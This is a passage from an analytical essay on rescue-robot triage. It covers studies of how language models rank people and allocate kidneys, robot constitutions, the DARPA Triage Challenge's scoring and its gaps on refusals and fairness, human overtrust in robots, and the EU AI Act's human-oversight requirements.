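A robot's rule could meet the first condition more easily than a doctor's judgement can, because it is written down before anyone needs rescuing. The second would exclude a preference based on contempt for overweight people, however many people shared it. The third lets older residents demand to know why age matters at all when the robot already considers their chance of survival, which is better for them than a small share of the vote.

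An appeal can't help someone who is already in the water, so appeals would have to concern the rule and take place between emergencies, perhaps after a drill or a rescue that went badly. Fair-minded people might still disagree about age after hearing every argument, and some of them would then consider the procedure's decision wrong. But the procedure would at least give them reasons they could challenge, which a survey percentage does not. The survey could still be useful as evidence for the people who write the rule.

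### Language models that rank people

A robot can use a language model to choose its actions without anyone writing a rule about whom to help. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called SayCan. The robot gives the model an instruction and a list of actions. The model estimates the probability that each action is a suitable next step, and the robot multiplies this by its own chance of performing the action successfully. The robot then performs the action with the highest product.

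Azeem and colleagues told two early models that they were a rescue robot and had to give a person low, medium or high priority. The only information about the person was a label such as "Kenyan" or "blind". GPT-3.5 gave low priority to people described as white, able-bodied, atheist or "normal". Mistral 7B gave low priority to white and able-bodied people, and also to Indians, Kenyans and Buddhists.

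Apart from Mistral's treatment of nationality and religion, Azeem and colleagues consider these results mostly positive, because disasters often hit disabled people and ethnic minorities harder. That seems too generous, since a label is poor evidence of how badly someone needs help in a particular flood. The models' output could also depend on the word used for a group rather than on the group itself. In another task, GPT-3.5 predicted that an office would be dirty if its occupant was a "gypsy" person, but not if the occupant was Romani.

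Both models are long out of date, so these results provide little evidence about current robots. Later studies gave newer models harder choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) had models allocate a single kidney. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used clinical cases in which two defensible options served different values. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests.

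| Study | Models tested | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Haiku; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro; DeepSeek-V3 and R1; Gemma 3 27B; Llama 3.3 70B | Which of two patients gets a kidney |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, 4.1, 5 and OSS-20B; Claude 4 Sonnet; Gemini 2.5 Flash; Gemma 3 27B; Llama 3.3 70B; Qwen3-14B; Mistral Small 3.2; DeepSeek-V3 | 208 dilemmas about rare diseases |
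| Chandak and colleagues | 12 models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 | 50 clinical dilemmas, also put to 25 physicians |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families | Who gets a kidney when one patient's habits may have caused the illness |

### Whether the answer depends on the wording

Chandak and colleagues asked each model about every case ten times. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. For three of the models, the researchers also reworded the morally important sentences. This changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, compared with 3% when they repeated the same question. Reversing the moral content of those sentences changed 23%. The models were fairly stable under rewording, but it is a little worrying that most of their decisions also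 stayed the same after the reversal.

Stability has a drawback when the right answer is disputed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A patient who dislikes one doctor's advice in such a case can find another doctor who disagrees. But if every rescue robot in a country runs the same model, their decisions will go against the same kind of person every time.

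Other changes of wording mattered more. Hosseini and colleagues found that models were much less likely to describe a patient as "at fault" for missing out on a kidney than as "responsible" for it, while people treated the two terms alike. Zhao and colleagues report that in GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that favoured autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was making the decision as when a committee was, which they call an authority bias. But the individuals and committees appeared in different cases, which may have differed in other ways. A cleaner test would change only who decides.

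### Whether a model ever draws lots

Dickerson and colleagues offered models a coin toss as a third option. People used it across most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. Several models also ranked patients by one feature above all others. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. No designer chose these strict rankings, and they have the same faults as any other strict ranking.

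A year later, Hosseini and colleagues found almost the opposite. The models they tested rated patients as responsible for habits such as smoking or heavy drinking about as strongly as people did (an average of 4.43 out of 5, against 4.42 for people). Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually chose at random, and their responses described deciding by behaviour as unfair. Longer reasoning, if anything, made the models choose at random more often.

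The newer models may have different priorities, but the prompts also differed. In the earlier study, drinking was one item in a neutral list. The later study's prompt said that the other patient had received the kidney because of this patient's "negative attribute", which seems likely to prompt an objection. Until someone tests the same models with both versions, a designer can't know whether a robot would draw lots in a real shortage.

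Hosseini and colleagues describe the gap between people and models as normative disagreement, and the models aren't obviously wrong. They roughly followed the World Medical Association's rule for doctors, which leaves out blame. A company that trained its robots to match public opinion would remove this restraint.

Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions that people had made. The best of them, Qwen3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% at predicting people's choices between two patients. The models also learned to choose a coin toss, but over 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. A decision tree, a simple program whose rules anyone can read, predicted the choices between patients slightly better than Qwen, at 78%. If a designer wants a robot to follow the public, the tree is the better tool, because the public can check it. She should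 also leave any lottery to ordinary code, since language models are bad at choosing randomly, according to earlier work that Dickerson and colleagues cite.

### Whether a model heeds a refusal

Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight physicians and twelve language models gave to each of the four principles of medical ethics. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 44% of the total weight. GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave it between 6% and 13%. The other eight models gave it a weight within the range of individual physicians.

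These weights depend on how the researchers labelled each option. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The comparison between models and physicians changed less, and GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians.

In Zhao and colleagues' cases, by contrast, every model tended to prefer autonomy to the patient's welfare. The models preferred justice to both, choosing it in between 57% and 70% of the cases in which it appeared. Zhao and colleagues say the models favoured equal shares over need, but their definition of "equality" concerns whether a very expensive therapy uses up too much of a health budget. Choosing it may therefore reflect thrift more than egalitarianism. A patient turned down on these grounds has presumably asked for costly treatment rather than refused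 it, so turning her down may be compatible with respecting her autonomy.

None of the four studies separates refusing help from demanding it ahead of someone in greater need, which is the distinction that matters most for a rescue robot. A good test would describe the same competent woman in the same flooded building, refusing help in half of the versions and demanding priority in the other half. A robot that respects autonomy should obey the refusal almost every time but treat the demand as a request.

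The model's explanation would be a poor substitute for this test. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) found that most models gave technically correct answers to clinical dilemmas without pointing out that principles conflicted. The newer models that Chandak and colleagues tested usually mentioned the values on both sides but still made the same choice nearly every time. A robot could likewise acknowledge a man's right to stay in his house and still remove him from it.

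### Written constitutions for robots

Designers can also give a model a list of rules, often called a constitution, as Google DeepMind has tried with robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a collection of tests for whether a model recognises dangerous situations and actions. After a program amended one of the paper's generated constitutions, the model's score rose from 68.7% to 80.6%. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), engineers then trained Google's robot-reasoning models on such questions and measured how often their answers matched people's judgements of what was safe. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a second version with more kinds of injury and new tasks about physical constraints. Such training should make robots less likely to hurt people by accident, but training a robot to recognise that a slab could crush somebody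 doesn't train it to choose which of two people to dig out first.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) covers broader moral choices, drawn from decisions that robots and AI systems make in 824 works of science fiction and science writing. A language model recalled these decisions and suggested alternatives. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, then judged which decisions were acceptable. Its judgements matched those of human raters 79.4% of the time without a constitution and up to 95.8% with one.

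The improvement is less impressive than it looks. There were only three raters, and the figures cover only the 189 of 264 answers on which they all agreed. The model also had an easier question with a constitution, because it only had to say whether an answer broke the rules, not whether the answer was desirable. The 95.8% figure was the best result from 182 constitutions.

That best constitution was an amended version of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The original laws scored 91.0%, only nine answers fewer, but a high score on cases where everyone agrees doesn't guarantee that a constitution will work in cases that divide people. The original laws would be a terrible guide to dealing with people who refuse help, because they rank preventing harm above obeying orders. A robot that followed them would have to drag a competent man out of his flooding house even if he wanted to stay. It would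 also have no rule for choosing between two people who both needed help.

### Estimates and values

Language models could also help a committee choose a rule before an emergency. In *Simulating Ethics* (2025), a panel of models playing different characters debates how an English health board should allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Such a debate might raise arguments the board had missed. It can't replace consultation, because having a model play a patient doesn't give actual patients a say.

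*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) offers a more promising division of labour. It separates a triage decision into the probability that a patient needs emergency care and a value judgement about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send somebody to hospital unnecessarily. The researchers asked models for each part separately, and in some versions they stated the value judgement themselves. The ratio of the two harms sets a threshold probability, as it does for overriding a refusal, and a consistent model should send anyone above it to hospital.

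A fire service could use the same method. The model would estimate the danger to each person, a public procedure would set the ratio, and testers could check whether the robot's decisions matched those estimates and the ratio. But the ratio shouldn't apply when a competent person refuses rescue.

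## What should be left to the people at the scene

Even if a public procedure has settled a rescue robot's rules in advance, somebody has to apply them at the scene. The DARPA Triage Challenge final, held from 5 to 13 November 2026, tested one way for robots and people to share that work. At Disaster City, a training centre in Texas, robots searched for actors with simulated wounds, and medics decided whom to treat.

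### How robots and medics divided the work

RoboScout, the winning team from the University of Maryland, used drones to search open ground and three robot dogs to search buildings, cellars and the space under vehicles. In the rounds that paired robots with medics, the medics could enter ten minutes after the drones set off.

The dogs had to stay at least two metres from every casualty, so they measured vital signs by camera. According to Infobae, each dog pointed a camera at a person's forehead and cheeks, where the skin changes colour very slightly with every heartbeat. Software calculated the pulse from the frequency of those changes. A 3D camera measured breathing from the movement of the chest. An AI system called Morty then calculated each person's evacuation priority using statistics from real trauma cases.

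DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) defined the correct priorities, which depended mainly on whether people moved and spoke normally.

| Evacuation priority | Casualty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Alive but unresponsive |
| 2 | Abnormal alertness |
| 3 | Normal alertness, but unable to walk |
| 4 | Able to walk, or dead |

RoboScout's operators used manual control for almost 40% of each run, but only to steer. The rules barred them from marking casualties on an image or correcting the software's assessments. The medics therefore supplied the human judgement about the casualties, and they could ignore the software's ranking.

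RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while two medics working without robots found about half. This is good evidence that robots help medics find people at a large and confusing site. It doesn't show that the ranking helped, because the assisted medics also had a map the drones had started making ten minutes earlier. To test the ranking, DARPA would need to give other medics the same map without the priorities.

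It is unclear how many casualties there were in the scenario about a tornado at an outdoor market. Infobae reports 54. TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* repeats that figure but also gives 34 for each semi-final scenario, including this one. DARPA's rules don't specify a number. The higher figure may include people with trivial injuries or none, but neither outlet explains the difference.

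The actors also limited what the final could test, because they couldn't fake an abnormal pulse. The organisers instead measured athletes on exercise bikes and endurance athletes whose resting pulse was about 40. These measurements show whether a camera can detect a fast or slow heartbeat in a healthy person, but the camera may do worse with someone who has lost a lot of blood, since blood loss makes the skin pale.

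RoboScout's leader, Derek Paley, admitted that nothing worked on the first day. The team retrained its models overnight, which rescuers at a real disaster could hardly do. UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства* reports that DARPA's programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, said the models still needed checking against data from real trauma patients. But Herschbach quotes DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, as saying that the contest had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams.

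### What the score rewarded

Infobae reports that RoboScout won for saving the most lives, but under DARPA's rules, reaching dying casualties in time earned only a fifth of the ordinary points.

| Achievement | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Medics reach severely injured people in time to treat them | 20 |
| Robots find casualties quickly | 25 |
| Robots sort casualties quickly and correctly | 25 |
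| The final evacuation priorities are correct | 15 |
| The first evacuation vehicles carry priority 1 casualties | 15 |
| Bonus: robots operate without manual control at least 60% of the time | 15 |

If ten people would die without treatment, reaching each of them was worth two points, so the bonus for unsupervised operation was worth as much as reaching seven or eight of them. RoboScout kept its manual control just low enough to qualify for the bonus.

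The points for finding someone fell steadily over 25 minutes. With 34 casualties, a team earned about 0.71 points for finding a person in the open after one minute and about 0.15 for finding one in a cellar after 20 minutes. A team that wanted a high score would search the easy ground first, much as the simulated drone in Oxford searched the crowded centre. The points for treating dying people reduced this incentive, because a dying person in a cellar counted as much as one in the street.

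The score did not measure fairness between groups. A team lost no extra points if everyone it missed was elderly, or if its pulse readings were less accurate on dark skin, a plausible weakness in a method based on skin colour.

The score also made no allowance for a refusal. Robots reported each casualty's location, triage category, injuries, alertness and vital signs, but the reports had no field for what the person wanted. Suppose a woman who can't walk tells a robot dog to leave her and help her husband. Her coherent answer would count as evidence of normal alertness, which could lower her evacuation priority from 2 to 3, but no one would learn what she had asked for.

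A man who lay still and refused to speak to the robot dog would count as unresponsive under DARPA's definitions, so he would get priority 1. So would a deaf man who lay still because he hadn't heard the question.

Teams could have built refusals into the medics' app, but would have earned no points for it. They also couldn't rely on an operator to notice a refusal, because the rules prohibited human communication between teams and casualties.

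The contest also did not test the hardest question about fairness, which is how to choose between people with equal priority. The first evacuation vehicles had between 4 and 12 seats, and a team got full marks for filling them with any priority 1 casualties. If nine people had priority 1 and there were six seats, the software could leave behind the last three on its list. DARPA had no reason to choose between theories of allocation for a contest about sensors, but a fire service that bought the winning system would still need a rule for deciding which three to leave behind.

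### Whether a human decision settles the problem

One could argue that a robot needs no view about fairness or autonomy if it only advises a medic and the medic has the time and information to make an independent decision.

Tucker (2026) describes a demonstration that RoboScout staged before the final, with two dozen victims of a simulated motorway crash. A medic, James Martin, watched coloured pins appear on his tablet: red for high need, yellow for lower need and black for dead. Before seeing any victims in person, he told his partner, "You go to 22, I'll go to 1." This was a sensible use of the system, and Martin thought one woman he treated would otherwise have died. But the ranking largely determined where both medics went first.

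The ranking also determines which mistakes people at the scene can discover. A medic who goes to a wrongly red pin finds the error on arrival and loses a minute or two, but nobody may go to check a wrongly black one. DARPA's definition of a dead casualty required no visible breathing and no response, which could also describe an unconscious person whose chest is hidden under a coat or rubble. The scoring for sorting casualties penalized marking a living person as dead no more than any other wrong category. A safer system would send a robot back to every black pin. RoboScout's robots returned to casualties during a run, whereas the runner-up's drones could assess each person only once.

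Anyone the robots fail to detect doesn't appear on the map. Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the team, warns in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots miss people who look unlike anything in their training data, such as someone half buried in rubble or missing a limb. Humans are better at recognising such cases, but a medic who trusts the map has less reason to look around. The map should therefore show where the robots haven't searched, so that nobody assumes those areas are empty.

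People can trust a robot even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. The robot performed badly on the way for half of them. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and the robot pointed to an exit that the participants hadn't used. All 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in.

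The experiment was small and old, and participants may have assumed that researchers wouldn't put them in danger. Its result also differs from that of the virtual evacuation Wagner described, in which an earlier mistake made people less likely to follow the robot. But a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a similar problem without smoke or alarms. People had to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone mission, and a robot randomly disagreed with some of their answers. Participants changed their minds in most of those cases, which made them considerably less accurate.

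Neither experiment tested medics. A trained medic might resist bad advice better than a student, and following a ranking that is usually right is usually wise. The danger is that medics will follow a ranking they could have recognised as wrong. They could practise with rankings that contain deliberate errors, to learn what the errors look like and how often to expect them.

The robots in the demonstration also spoke to casualties before any medic reached them. One robot dog photographed a victim and told him that a medic would be there soon. This was not guaranteed, because the medics were free to go elsewhere. The dog could instead have told him that it had reported his position and that he should keep calling for help.

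### Human discretion and fixed rules

A medic's freedom to depart from the ranking should depend partly on what she can notice that the software can't. The clearest example is a refusal, where she can hear that a man who says "no" means "not yet". She can also accept his decision on behalf of the rescue service. Supporters of fixed rules could reply that the robot dogs already hold conversations and have more time to listen than a medic with 30 patients. That is a good reason to let a robot record a refusal and ask what the person wants, but a weaker reason to let it take someone off the list, since a mistake could be fatal and the medic can often check in a few seconds.

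Medics can also notice cases that the people who wrote a rule didn't foresee. Under DARPA's definitions, for example, a casualty had priority 1 if both speech and movement were absent, and priority 2 if both were abnormal. Any other combination counted as normal alertness. Suppose a man is twitching and speaking confusedly, which gives him priority 2. If he gets worse and falls silent but still twitches, his speech is absent and his movement abnormal, so on a literal reading his alertness is now normal and he drops to priority 3. If he then stops moving, he rises to priority 1.

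A medic would see at once that the silent man was getting worse. But anyone who reads the definitions can find this flaw, and DARPA could correct it quickly, whereas a medic's own bad habits are harder to find and correct. So the example supports discretion during an emergency and written rules between emergencies.

Another argument for discretion is that someone must be accountable for the decision. A medic can explain her decision to a bereaved family and lose her licence if she was reckless. However, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a ranking she had no time to check. If she went to the red pins first and a woman with a yellow pin died, the people who chose the sensors and thresholds should be responsible for the pin's colour, and the medic for what she could see herself.

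The main arguments for a fixed rule are speed and consistency, and Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions* gives both as aims of the contest. Software can rank dozens of people while a medic is still examining the first. It can also treat similar casualties alike, which human triage officers often fail to do, though this consistency is an advantage only if the rule is right.

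A fixed rule also limits favouritism. A medic may go first to a colleague, or to whoever screams loudest, perhaps without realising it. Software can also be biased, for instance against people who don't understand its spoken questions, but testers can look for that before it is used in an emergency.

These arguments suggest that a medic should depart from the ranking when she knows a fact that the software missed or couldn't use, such as a refusal or signs of hidden bleeding, but not when she would simply weigh age or prognosis differently. The public procedure has already settled those weights. She could record her reason briefly on the tablet, and the rescue service could later check it against the robots' video.

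The line will sometimes be hard to draw. A medic who wants to help a child first might convince herself that the child looks worse than the software reported. The record would at least show a pattern if she did this often. If the rule seemed monstrous in a particular case, few people would want her to obey it just because a committee had approved it.

RoboScout's tactics show the value of keeping time for judgement. TecnoAndroid reports that in the final, the team stopped treatment five minutes before the end to review everyone's priority, and found that three people who had seemed stable had internal bleeding. The scoring rules encouraged this, because DARPA judged evacuation priorities by each casualty's condition in the last five minutes. A real emergency has no fixed end, so a rescue service would have to schedule such reviews itself.

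People at the scene will have more to decide once robots can move casualties, which Pamplin regards as the next step. He warns that moving someone without knowing exactly what is wrong could injure or kill them. A robot that can move people could also override a refusal it failed to understand. A robot dog that misunderstands "leave me alone" now takes an unwanted photograph, but a later model might drag the person out of the building.

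### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats this kind of software as high-risk. Annex III lists AI systems that classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or prioritize their dispatch, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The list would probably include a civilian version of RoboScout's software. The Act doesn't apply to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

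A supplier should not be able to avoid the classification by arguing that its robots only advise. Article 6 exempts some systems that do preparatory work and don't materially influence the decision, but a ranking that sends two medics to particular casualties before they have seen anyone surely does influence it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

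These are sensible requirements, but a medic could have full authority to ignore a pin and still have no time to question it. Overseeing the system's output also does little for people it failed to detect. A rescue service could provide better oversight by having a second person, away from the casualties, watch the video, look for gaps in the search and listen to recorded refusals. DARPA's rules would have prohibited much of this, because DARPA was testing whether the software could work alone.

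The requirements for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. Until then, a European fire service that buys triage robots can write the same requirements into its contract, and can also require a field for recording refusals and a map of the places the robots haven't searched.
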